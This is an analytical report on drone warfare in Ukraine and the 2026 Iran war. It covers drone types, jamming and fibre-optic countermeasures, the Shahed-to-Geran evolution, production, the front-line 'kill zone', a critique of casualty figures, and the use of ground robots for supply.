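# Drone warfare in Ukraine and Iran: front-line robots, the cost of cheap drones against expensive targets, and human control

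## The two wars and the machines used in them

Drone warfare is fighting with uncrewed vehicles, in the air, on the ground or at sea, that are steered by software or by a person at a distance. Only three countries had armed drones in 2010, and more than 40 had them by 2024, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre. The early models were mostly large aircraft that air forces bought in small numbers and expected to get back. Since 2022, the war in Ukraine has brought mass use of aerial drones cheap enough to lose by the thousand. In 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran sent long-range drones against bases, airports and oil facilities around the Persian Gulf.

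Military planners now argue about how much of a soldier's work such machines can take over, and about what happens when defenders have to shoot down cheap drones with expensive missiles. Diplomats and lawyers argue about how much of the decision to kill should be left to software.

### The wars

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, eight years after fighting began in the country's east. *Game of drones*, a commentary from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, describes a front more than 1,200 kilometres long, with fortifications and minefields all along it. Large formations can hardly manoeuvre there, so Russian troops advance in small, scattered groups. Ukraine was short of soldiers and, at times, artillery shells, and it turned to drones to make up for both. In June 2024 it created a separate branch of the armed forces for them, the Unmanned Systems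 Forces. The two sides agreed a truce for 9–11 May 2026 and accused each other of breaking it. Molloy, whose research runs to June 2026, describes the war as still under way in its fifth year.

The other war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at US military facilities in five Arab states and at the Gulf's energy industry, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which ships carry oil and gas out of the Gulf. Pakistan brokered a ceasefire on the night of 7–8 April and an interim deal on 14 June. The deal held for less than a month. Washington blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and struck back, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian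 Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. By 8 July the two countries were fighting again. A week later the United States restored its naval blockade of Iran's ports, according to Gambrell (2026) in *US, Iran ceasefire unravels*. American aircraft then hit bridges and power stations.

The heavy bombing has since died down without a settlement. In mid-November, *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) reported that each government was acting as if time were on its side, and that sources thought fighting could resume before diplomacy made progress. On 4 December, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, the blockade was still in force, tankers were still being attacked, and Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable.

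Most numbers about either war are claims by the people fighting it, who have reasons to exaggerate. A high production figure attracts contracts and foreign money. A high kill count helps a unit's standing and the public's morale, and two drone crews can each report the same burning truck in good faith. An air force that reports a drone as stopped may be counting one that lost its way and crashed. Sometimes the two sides disagree about whether an event happened. In early December, Iran announced mine strikes on tankers in the strait day after day, while the US military maintained that the waterway held no mines. Independent monitors had trouble confirming either claim.

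### The machines

The most familiar type is the camera quadcopter, a four-rotor drone of the kind photographers buy, such as the Mavic from the Chinese firm DJI. It hovers over the front and sends back pictures that gunners and other drone crews use to aim, and it can drop a light explosive. One Ukrainian operator told Molloy that an off-the-shelf Mavic flies 3 kilometres. With better antennas and signal boosters, the same model can fly 15 kilometres out and 15 back, given luck and no jamming.

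An FPV (first-person-view) drone is also small and usually has four rotors, but its pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's nose. The pilot flies it into the target, where its charge explodes, so it is rarely reused. It is agile enough to target the hatch of an armoured vehicle or chase a running soldier.

Heavy bomber drones are large multirotors that carry kilograms of bombs or mines, drop them from above and return to reload. An operator flies them using a camera. Mid-range strike drones hit vehicles, depots and radars well behind the front. They have fixed wings, which carry a larger charge further than rotors can on the same power. The Russian Molniya is a small fixed-wing model that pilots steer by camera, like an FPV drone. Russian crews also use it to carry a small FPV drone most of the way to a target, and the FPV drone then continues alone.

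One-way attack drones are small uncrewed aircraft with tens of kilograms of explosive in their bodies, used against targets hundreds of kilometres away. The basic versions follow a route that their crew programs before launch. Most drones of this type are modelled on the Iranian Shahed-136.

Ground robots run on wheels or tracks, and an operator steers them by radio or satellite link. They can haul loads that no soldier could carry, but they are slow, and mud or a shell crater may stop them. Sea drones are low, fast boats that explode against a ship or do other jobs on the water. US forces destroyed two Iranian sea drones, one on 29 November and one on 3 December 2026. US Central Command said the drones were laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

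Very roughly, an FPV drone costs hundreds of dollars, a camera quadcopter a few thousand, a one-way attack drone tens of thousands (estimates for the Shahed vary widely) and an explosive sea drone hundreds of thousands. Heavy bombers and ground robots mostly fall between the quadcopter and the sea drone. One firmer figure is the average price in Ukrainian state purchases. OSW reports contracts in 2024 for 1.6 million drones at a total of 114 billion hryvnias, or about $1,700 apiece across all types.

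### How a pilot flies an FPV drone, and what stops it

An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's stick movements to the drone and the other carrying the camera's picture to the pilot's goggles. The pilot needs both until impact because the drone cannot locate its target on its own.

Jamming means transmitting noise on a link's frequency, strongly enough that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. A jammer near the target has an advantage because the strength of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot's transmitter and a jammer are equally powerful, with the pilot 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer beside the target, 100 metres from the drone. The jammer is a hundred times closer, so its noise reaches the drone 100², or 10,000, times stronger than the pilot's commands. Directional antennas and better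 coding reduce some of this advantage, but the drone is always flying away from its pilot and towards the enemy's jammers. Jamming the drone's video from near the target is harder, because the noise has to overpower the video signal at the pilot's receiver, kilometres away.

Hills, woods and rows of buildings between pilot and drone also weaken or cut both links, because these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines. The problem is worst in the final dive, when the drone drops below the treetops. Crews respond by raising their antennas or keeping a second drone overhead to relay the signal. Bad weather also causes problems, as fog and heavy rain hide the target from the camera, strong wind pushes light drones around, and cold drains the batteries.

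Both armies have spent years trying to get around jamming. In 2023 most FPV drones used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 crews were using frequencies from roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz, Molloy reports, and neither side's jammers along the front could cover the whole range. With older analogue video, anyone who tuned a portable receiver to the right frequency could watch the pilot's picture and work out what the drone was about to hit. Digital links that hop between frequencies have made this much harder. Jamming still neutralised up to 75 per cent of the drones both sides used in 2024, according to estimates that OSW cites.

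The most thorough answer to jamming is to do without radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries the picture and the commands, so jammers and hills cannot block them. Fibre-optic drones are more expensive and less agile than radio-controlled ones, need bigger batteries and carry smaller charges. Ukrainian units had early models in 2023, but Ukraine's developers then concentrated on software that steers the last stretch of the flight. Russia introduced its own fibre-optic drones in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025. OSW counts them among the main Russian advantages in driving Ukrainian forces out of the Kursk region. Ukrainian units began to receive a new generation of fibre-optic drones only in April 2025.

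### From the Shahed-136 to the Geran-2

*From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the Shahed family of drones from their development in Iran to their use by Russia. It reports that the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that holds much of Yemen, were the first to use them, against Saudi Arabia in 2019. Russia received its first shipment in mid-August 2022. On 13 September, Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage of an Iranian-made Shahed near Kupiansk that already bore a Russian name, Geran-2.

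It was a triangular flying wing 3.5 metres long and 2.5 metres across, with a warhead of about 54 kilograms and a 50-horsepower piston engine that Iran had copied from a German one. It navigated by satellite. When jammers disrupted the signal, an inertial unit, which works out position from the drone's own accelerations and turns, kept it from straying too far off its route. Operators could not send it commands after launch, and it could not transmit whether it had hit anything.

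About two months after that first wreck, a Russian delegation travelled to Iran to complete a $1.75 billion deal to make the drone in Russia. A plant in the Alabuga economic zone in Tatarstan began by assembling Iranian parts, and in 2023 a second manufacturer, Kupol, started a parallel line in Izhevsk. Engineers at Izhevsk replaced the Iranian engine with Chinese copies of the same German design, and the Iranian electronics and warhead with Russian ones. Alabuga improvised more. In November 2023 one of its drones was found in Ukraine with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin, which students at the plant's polytechnic may have added.

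The Russians made most of the changes in response to something the Ukrainians had done. They countered satellite jamming with antennas that have several receiving elements, which combine their signals to cancel noise from particular directions. CSIS's rule of thumb is that four elements can cancel three sources of jamming and eight can cancel seven. The Geran had four elements in 2023, eight by January 2025 and sixteen by that March. Ukrainian jammers kept up to some extent. Early in 2026, a Ukrainian air force official said that electronic warfare neutralised nearly half of the Gerans on some nights.

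By mid-2025 almost every Geran had a modem. That summer Russian crews began to add radios that relayed signals from drone to drone, so that a chain of them in the air could connect an operator in Russia with a drone deep inside Ukraine. A Geran with a camera and such a radio can circle, look for a target and change course on command, so part of the fleet had in effect become remotely piloted aircraft. The warheads also grew, to about 90 kilograms at Alabuga and over 100 at Izhevsk.

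The Geran-3, a jet-powered version, reached about 480 kilometres an hour, twice the top speed of the Geran-2, but its Iranian-designed body was too weak for the forces at that speed. Russia introduced the redesigned Geran-4 and Geran-5 in 2026, and in August Ukrainian military intelligence reported that production of the Geran-3 had stopped. Other countries have also copied the original Iranian design. China showed its version in 2024, and the United States first used its own, called LUCAS, in its 2026 campaign against Iran.

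### How many, and from whose parts

Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024, according to OSW, which expected more than 4.5 million in 2025, including over 2 million FPV drones. Molloy also gives 4.5 million for 2025 but counts them all as FPV drones. OSW's count fits better with Molloy's own figure for use at the front, an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or about 2.4 million over the year. If all 4.5 million were FPV drones, about two million would be unaccounted for, though some may have been in storage or in transit. For 2026, Molloy reports capacity to double output if foreign funding lasts, and a potential of 20 million drones a year. Both figures describe what factories could make with enough money, not actual deliveries.

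Russia and Iran publish no totals that outsiders can check. Outsiders can see the structure of Russia's industry, which has two Geran producers that were switching to new jet models in 2026. One clue for Iran is its launch rate, which was lower after combat resumed than before the ceasefire, according to Park in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. The drop could reflect damaged factories or stocks held back for later, but the launch rate alone is not enough to tell which.

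All of this production depends on China. Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 Chinese drones under 7 kilograms in 2024, 98 per cent of its imports in that weight class. The Chinese share was about 32 per cent for drones between 7 and 25 kilograms and 9.5 per cent for heavier ones. Ukrainian factories also buy Chinese motors, batteries, cameras and circuits, and about 90 per cent of the optical fibre on the market comes from China. Russia's Geran also contains Chinese engines, antennas, modems and radios, according to CSIS.

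These figures do not give the Chinese share of a drone's price. Still, a small drone is mostly assembled from parts that Chinese factories already make in huge numbers for hobbyists and electronics firms, and it seems unlikely that anyone could match its price soon without them. Ukrainian manufacturers are trying to reduce this dependence and have developed products such as a Ukrainian-made quadcopter nicknamed the Shmavik. President Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had halted drone deliveries to Ukraine and the European Union, but OSW found no such halt in the customs data. Most of the goods reach Ukraine through third countries, especially Poland, so a Chinese ban on sales to Ukraine alone would probably achieve little.

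## How small drones made the ground near the front deadly

Small drones are cheap enough that both armies in Ukraine keep some over the front at all hours. This has created what soldiers call the "kill zone", a belt of ground on both sides of the front where drone crews are likely to see and strike anything that moves.

The term "kill zone" predates the drones in Ukraine. According to Militarnyi's *The Kill Zone of Modern Warfare*, US Army doctrine uses it for the ground where soldiers in an ambush concentrate their fire, usually in short bursts. Ukraine's kill zone runs the length of the front, and the danger hardly lets up. A sergeant in a Ukrainian drone battalion told Militarnyi that around 50 drones were in the area at any given moment.

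Older weapons, such as mines and artillery, also make this ground deadly. In NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026), Senior Lieutenant Taras Myshak of Ukraine's 59th Assault Brigade described a belt full of Russian drones, mines and artillery, under nonstop surveillance. Russian troops face much the same on their side. The weapons are more dangerous together because mines keep vehicles on a few known roads, drone crews watch those roads, and gunners fire at what the crews find.

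### From sighting to strike

A strike usually begins with a camera quadcopter hovering over the front, or a fixed-wing reconnaissance drone circling further back. Many have thermal cameras, so darkness gives little protection. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), describes several enemy drones watching every kilometre of the front continuously. Infantrymen also report targets. According to Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's Kill Zone*, two or three of them share a tiny dugout as lookouts and call in drones instead of shooting, which could give away their position.

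Whoever finds a target marks it on a shared digital map. Ukraine's best-known system for this is Delta, which combines drone video and reports from many units. An officer at a command post decides whether the target is worth a drone and assigns it to a crew within range. Kostiuk and colleagues think that sorting through all the incoming video is now harder than seeing the enemy, and that a unit's advantage depends on how fast it can do this.

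The crew then launches an FPV drone, or a heavy bomber drone if the target is likely to stay in place. Developers want software that assigns targets in seconds, but an FPV drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour still needs six minutes to cover 10 kilometres. The reconnaissance drone stays overhead so that its operator can guide the pilot in, check the result and ask for another drone if the target is still moving. The operator also keeps the recording, which Ukrainian commanders can use to verify strikes and count casualties.

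Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024) describes a strike that a commander called Pip directed on a winter night. A Russian soldier was creeping through the snow, apparently unaware of the drone above. The crew dropped a bomb, the screen flared, and the soldier lay still. The team celebrated briefly, then moved on to the next attack.

### One truck, and the soldiers beyond it

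Journalist David Kirichenko rode with a drone battalion of Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade as it resupplied one of its crews. CEPA's *Suicide Squads and the Fight for Ukraine* describes a pickup truck loaded with FPV drones and explosives that has to enter a zone 10 to 15 kilometres deep. The soldiers drive at night. Near the front, Kirichenko writes in Asia Times, the driver switched off the headlights, put on night-vision goggles and continued over a cratered road. Driving fast risked wrecking the truck, which would have left everyone stranded in the open.

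To ambush vehicles on such roads, Russian crews land fibre-optic drones on rooftops or by the roadside and power them down, in some cases for weeks, until a vehicle comes along. *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, explains that these ambushes are hard to prevent because a drone on a cable is immune to jamming and transmits no radio signal that electronic sensors could detect.

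Vehicles cannot safely drive all the way to the front. A Ukrainian soldier near Kostiantynivka said that they were in danger within 10 kilometres of it and "good as finished" within five. Another, near Dobropillya, said that driving supplies forward was virtually suicidal and that soldiers walked up to 14 kilometres to deliver them. Relieving infantry means sending one group in through the danger zone and bringing another out, so units leave their infantry in place for long periods.

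Attackers have to cross the same ground. The Russians typically send two or three soldiers at a time, who move from cover to cover and try to slip between Ukrainian positions. Defenders who shoot at them reveal their own position, which Russian observers map for a later strike, according to The Debrief. If the defenders hold their fire, the soldiers may get through.

Cover protects soldiers less than it used to. Andriy Meskov, a Ukrainian drone pilot, was returning from an assignment with two comrades when FPV drones chased them into a building. One bounced off Meskov's helmet and exploded beside his leg, shattering the knee. A ground robot eventually carried him out. According to Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), the chief doctor at the Kharkiv hospital that treated him said evacuation now took more than three days on average, whereas military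 doctors used to aim for treatment within an hour. The hospital once received a soldier who had worn a tourniquet for over two months.

### How the belt grew

FPV drones arrived at the front in early 2023, and the belt of ground they made deadly was shallow at first. Ukrainian soldiers put its depth in 2024 at 500 metres to 2 kilometres. By August 2025, ISW was reporting at least 10 kilometres. On 6 February 2026, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, spoke of 15 to 20 kilometres (Litnarovych, 2026, *Ukraine's Combat Drone Effectiveness Jumps From 4% to 33%*). DW's *Ukraine's kill zone, where drones hunt humans* (2026) put the depth at up to 30 kilometres in May, and in June the analysts Lee and Putiata (2026) gave 15, 20 or more in *The Kill Zone*. By October, NPR's Myre described a band 16 to 32 kilometres (10 to 20 miles) wide.

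The figures are judgements about where the risk becomes serious, not instrument measurements, and they vary with the sector, the weather and who is judging. It is not always clear whether a figure covers one side of the front or both. I trust the overall increase and its rough size more than any single number.

The deadly belt near the front grew mainly because the drones' range grew. An ordinary FPV drone flies 5 to 15 kilometres, or further with a relay drone. Russian fibre-optic drones reached about 7 kilometres in early spring 2025 and about 20 by summer. Fibre also allowed drones to fly in forests, and Ukrainian drivers near Lyman were surprised when drones began following them along woodland roads.

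Beyond the belt, both sides now attack roads and depots with longer-range drones. There are fewer drones for each kilometre of road far behind the front, and crews look for trucks, fuel, air defences and command posts rather than the lone soldiers they may attack closer in. Most journeys there succeed, but all are now risky. People sometimes count this area as part of the kill zone, which makes the zone sound 100 kilometres deep or more.

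Russia was the first to do this on a large scale. In July 2025, Ukraine temporarily closed to civilians parts of a highway that ran 25 to 54 kilometres from the front. Small drones can destroy vehicles on a highway or bridge, though they can't carry enough explosive to destroy the highway or bridge itself. Russian crews extended their reach in January 2026 by fitting drones with terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February, and ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) found that the block was already weakening the attacks on Ukrainian supply lines.

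That spring, Ukraine overtook Russia in the drone war. President Zelensky said in early May that Ukraine was making twice as many strikes at 20 kilometres or more as in March, and four times as many as in February. Dmytro Putiata, a drone operator and analyst, said in the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) that the Russians had moved their depots and command posts, which had been 60 to 80 kilometres back, to 100 or 120. Shells and rations then have to travel further before they reach the kill zone.

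### What the casualty figures count

By most estimates drones now cause the large majority of casualties in Ukraine. But the figures people quote for this come from different kinds of evidence, and some don't measure casualties.

The most familiar estimate, from the French institute Ifri, is that drones caused under 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and over 70 to 80 per cent by 2025. For this, Kostiuk and colleagues cite a November 2025 interview with Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands a platoon of drone operators. He may well be right, but this is one officer's estimate, and his own branch gets the credit for those casualties. News agencies make the estimate sound much firmer when they repeat it as the institute's finding.

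Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, also estimated that drones caused 70 to 80 per cent of deaths and injuries across both sides, according to Politico's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Intelligence services rarely explain how they reach their figures, so this could be independent confirmation, or the Latvians could have heard the same number from the same kind of officer.

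Hospital records would be a useful check, but they leave out everyone who died before reaching the hospital. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in radio warfare, cited one medical facility near Pokrovsk where FPV attacks along the roads accounted for 70 per cent of injuries, including injuries to civilians.

Kyiv Independent's *A grim record* (2026) reports a casualty count from Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. Brovdi said drones killed or wounded 156,735 Russian soldiers between December 2025 and April 2026, and that each case was verified in Delta. That is about 31,000 a month.

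It is tempting to turn this into a percentage, and the result is a good illustration of the problem. For December alone, Brovdi counted 33,019 Russians struck by FPV or bomber drones, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine's Drones Killing Russian Troops Faster Than Kremlin Can Recruit New Ones*. Ukraine's figure for all Russian losses that month was about 35,000. That would give drones 94 per cent, far above anyone's estimate. The likely explanation is in Kabachynskyi (2026), in *Russia Hits Grim High in March 2026, Losing 35,351 Troops*, where the monthly totals appear as losses documented on video. Every drone strike comes with a camera. A soldier who steps on a mine at night usually dies unfilmed, and so drops out of the total. (Video can also mislead in the other direction, since it may show a soldier fall without showing how badly hurt the soldier is.)

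In February General Syrskyi said that drones made up about 60 per cent of the firepower used along the front and artillery about 40 per cent. These figures describe what Ukraine fires, whether or not it hits anyone. Drones can cause a different share of casualties without any contradiction, so neither share can be used to check the other. If, to use invented numbers, a brigade made 60 drone attacks and 40 artillery attacks, and one drone attack in five caused a casualty but only one artillery attack in ten did, drones would make up 60 per cent of the firepower but cause 12 of the 16 casualties, or 75 per cent.

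The same speech led to a widely repeated claim that drone effectiveness had jumped from 4 to 33 per cent. Those figures almost certainly refer to the share of damage done by one grouping of drone units that Ukraine set up in summer 2025. Drones as a whole were doing far more than 4 per cent of the damage by then. They accounted for 80 per cent of the targets Ukraine struck in 2025, according to Osborne's *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*, though that figure counts a soldier and a vehicle equally, as one target each.

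A guess of 70 to 80 per cent seems fair for recent casualties, but I wouldn't use it for anything that needs more precision.

Drones may also have made wounds more lethal. Zelensky said in March 2026 that 62 per cent of Russian casualties were now deaths. A source in the president's office put the share before 2025 at roughly 35 per cent. Nobody has independently verified this. CSIS's estimates for the whole war up to December 2025 imply about three soldiers wounded or missing for every one killed. Phillips O'Brien, a professor of strategic studies, told the Kyiv Independent that Zelensky's figure was not implausible, because FPV drones are accurate and the wounded are very hard to evacuate.

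### Have drones changed war fundamentally?

Military theorists use "revolution in military affairs" to mean a structural change in how armies fight, not just a better weapon. In *Does the Evolution of Drone Warfare in Ukraine Constitute a Revolution*, Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth (2026) distinguish it from a "military revolution", which historians usually reserve for upheavals that also remake states and societies. The dispute over Ukraine is mostly about whether the changes there amount to a revolution in military affairs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that, taken together, they meet the criteria.

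The best evidence for that view is that massed attacks have nearly disappeared. For most of the past century, an army that wanted to break through a defended line gathered tanks, infantry and guns opposite one part of it and struck before the defender could bring up reserves. Gathering them takes time, and in Ukraine today the defender can watch it happen and use cheap drones to start destroying vehicles before the attack begins. Valentyn Bohdanov, who commands a Ukrainian tank platoon, told Reuters that tanks would no longer enter an open field. His own T-72 sits under netting and is used as artillery. Rob Lee, an analyst of the Russian military, says that small infantry assaults have largely replaced attacks led by armour, though tanks still fight in towns and in bad weather.

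Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, was an early skeptic of the claim that new technology had transformed the war. Soon after Ukraine drove the Russians back in the Kharkiv region, Biddle (2022), in *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver*, disputed the idea that defenders would now always win, which many commentators had come to expect after Russia's failed offensives that year. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, Biddle (2023) argued that the war showed evolutionary change. Even the new tools had mostly produced familiar results, because each side had adapted with countermeasures that cancelled much of what the weapons could do. Biddle has also pointed out that experts overestimated the effects of dynamite, the machine gun and the aeroplane when those were new.

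Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) reached a similar verdict in *International Security* after examining other wars, in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh (the 2020 fighting). They describe air warfare as a contest in which each side tries to find the other while staying hidden. They concluded that drones don't by themselves favour the attacker, because air defences and jamming can stop them. Drones also don't make weak armies equal to strong ones, because they need costly support and skilled people, and they don't end close combat, because troops on the ground can hide.

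Both works predate most of what this section describes. Biddle was writing when FPV drones were new, and Calcara and colleagues studied large aircraft such as the Turkish Bayraktar, which are expensive and easy for radar to detect. The three conclusions therefore need to be checked against the evidence on small drones.

The claim about attackers has held up well and was, if anything, understated, since small drones have made attacking harder. The claim about weak armies looks less certain. Ukraine has used cheap drones to make up for a shortage of soldiers and shells, but it also depends on satellite links, software and training that a poor army could not easily copy. Infantry still have to fight at close range to take and hold ground, but they have become much easier to find. Soldiers can hide underground in twos and threes, but an army can't hide an attack by a thousand people.

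Later sceptics have mostly accepted that the drones matter but dispute why. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that they mainly substitute for capabilities the two armies lack, and have produced stalemate instead of decisive manoeuvre. Another essay there, whose authors say they are revising some of their earlier views, compares drones to medieval cavalry, drawing on War on the Rocks' reading of the historian Jeremy Black. On this account, cavalry dominated medieval battlefields because the institutions that had once trained good infantry had collapsed. Small drones may likewise dominate in Ukraine because neither side's aircraft can operate freely over the front. Kostiuk and colleagues, who are much more impressed by drones, also trace their rise partly to both sides' weakness in the air. An air force that could destroy drone crews, depots and relay stations from above might face a much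 thinner belt of deadly ground, though no one has tried this against an opponent with so many drones.

The stalemate also has other causes. Mines and artillery would make the belt dangerous even without drones, and machine guns still stop infantry in the open. Both armies are also short of soldiers, and an army with too few infantry would struggle to exploit a breakthrough even if it faced no drones. Ukraine's defence minister said in January 2026 that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave, according to *Over 168,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation*.

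The timing supports the sceptics' point that drones can't have caused the stalemate. Ukraine's summer offensive of 2023 failed to break through Russia's minefields and trenches when the kill zone, as soldiers now describe it, barely existed. Drones may still be what has kept the stalemate going.

### What the front did in 2026

Ukraine's new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in early December that Russia had taken about 1,700 square kilometres of Ukraine in 2026, while Russia claims 6,500 (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*). Spread over a front of 1,200 kilometres, the Ukrainian figure is an average advance of 1.4 kilometres in eleven months, and the Russian figure is 5.4. Both distances are less than the depth of the belt.

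By autumn Russia's advance had stopped. Russia lost a net 27 square kilometres in October, its second month of losses in a row, according to ISW's analysis in Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026). For November, ISW found a Russian net gain of under 20 square kilometres. The Black Bird Group, which also maps the war, found a Russian net loss of 88 square kilometres, according to Костенко's *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (2026). Two careful groups can disagree about whether Russia gained or lost ground in a month because control has become hard to define. Three soldiers in a cellar may be the only troops for hundreds of metres around, with enemy soldiers hiding to their rear, and a mapmaker has to decide which side controls the area.

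Ukraine's General Staff reported a record 68,104 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in November, according to *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera). In the same article, Konstantin Mashovets, a retired Ukrainian colonel, said Russian infiltration was working less well because Ukrainian troops had become better at finding the infiltrators and the Russians had fewer soldiers to send.

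Those two explanations are hard to separate because both factors changed during the same year. The economist Janis Kluge estimated that Russia was signing up about 29,000 soldiers a month, less than half the number Ukraine says it killed or seriously wounded in November (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026, *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*). Drones presumably caused most of those losses, so they also contributed to the manpower shortage.

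Evidence from the past two years suggests that drones can also help attackers. In summer 2025, Russian drone crews cut the supply roads to Ukrainian positions around Pokrovsk, and Russian infantry then advanced faster than they had in months. Lee thinks Russia had closed the gap in drones that year, and that this helped its offensives. In 2026 Ukraine had the better drones and the Russian advance stalled. It looks as though a side can advance, though slowly, if it can cut off supplies to the other's forward positions and has infantry to send. Ukraine's own gains have been small, with Russia losing 257 square kilometres in the three months to the end of November by the Black Bird Group's count.

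Neither side has found a way to move a large force across the belt. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that armour could do it again if armies learned to protect vehicles from drones and to win control of the air above them. It describes the Ukrainian units that use drones to destroy other drones as a first step. Lee thinks it is too soon to write off the tank. In February he said both armies were waiting for "the next technological breakthrough that will enable manoeuvring again".

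## Which front-line jobs machines have taken over

Ukraine now uses machines for much of the work of bringing ammunition and food to soldiers inside the kill zone, evacuating the wounded, and stopping the enemy from slipping past. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the Ukrainian army's central aim for the future battlefield is to take soldiers out of direct combat, largely because Russia has so many more of them.

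Replacing soldiers with robots can mean several things. Sometimes a machine does the job with nobody steering it, as a landmine guards a path. Far more often, a soldier does the job by remote control, watching a screen in a cellar while the robot is exposed to the danger. Soldiers may also work further from the enemy. A driver who used to take a pickup to the trenches may now stop 15 kilometres short and load a robot, which makes the rest of the trip.

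Remote control exposes fewer people to danger, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number the army needs. The head of Ark Robotics, a Ukrainian robotics company, estimates that at most 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that each additional drone generally requires another operator. General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, is more hopeful, forecasting that units making serious use of ground robots could need up to 30 per cent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 per cent fewer, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. Even then, the army would need operators and mechanics to keep the robots running.

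A widely quoted figure is weaker evidence that robots have saved lives than it seems, because it apparently comes from a model. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* says the Ukrainian General Staff reported that robots have cut casualties by up to 30 per cent. Bidochko attributes what is apparently the same figure to a 2024 General Staff model, which estimated what systematic use of robots could achieve. Ukrainian industry delivered only about 2,000 ground robots that year, so the army can hardly have measured such a drop by then.

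### Supply

Large trucks carry supplies to distribution points in the rear. Soldiers then move the loads to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally to their own backs. Each transfer shrinks the load and gives Russian observers another pattern to notice. A ground robot takes over the last part of the route, carrying 200 to 300 kilograms, according to Defence Ministry figures in InternetUA's *В Україні значно зросло використання наземних роботів на фронті* (2026).

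Ground robots mostly do supply and evacuation work. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of them, these jobs make up about 19 of every 20 tasks, and only 2 per cent are combat. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the Defence Ministry counted 31,398 missions across the army in October 2026, or one every 85 seconds on average, up from 7,511 in January. Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) describes all 31,398 as supply and evacuation, while Farrell says only that the total includes such missions. Combat missions are probably too rare for the difference to matter much.

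Ukraine's flying drones carry out far more missions than its ground robots. Soldiers logged more than 1.8 million mission results in September in Mission Control, the military's drone-mission software, according to Ukrinform's *У Mission Control за вересень зафіксували понад 1,8 мільйона виконаних місій* (2026). The ground robots' total for October, their record month, would be less than 2 per cent of that.

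Ground robot missions rose from 7,511 in January to 14,059 in May, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Over the same months, the number of units using the robots rose from 117 to 230, so the average unit logged about 64 missions in January and 61 in May. Practically all the growth therefore came from more units using robots, or at least from more units reporting that they did.

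Some units use robots far more than average. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tonnes in January 2025 and were delivering 300 tonnes a month a year later. At 200 to 300 kilograms a trip, 300 tonnes takes 1,000 to 1,500 trips, equal to 13 to 20 per cent of all the missions Ukraine recorded in January 2026.

Commanders of such units say that robots now do most of their hauling. In a November interview with the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske, battalion commander Andrii Kupriianov estimated that robots handled about 80 per cent of the Third Army Corps' front-line supply, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). Kupriianov commands only one battalion, so his figure for the corps is partly hearsay, but it is in line with other estimates. The Modern War Institute gives 80 per cent for the 3rd Assault Brigade and 90 per cent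 for the contested cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. Sources rarely specify whether these are shares of trips or of weight, or how far back "front-line" supply begins. Some of the most forward positions get almost all their food, water and ammunition from heavy aerial drones instead. The estimates are good evidence for well-equipped units, but they can't be reliably applied to the rest of the army.

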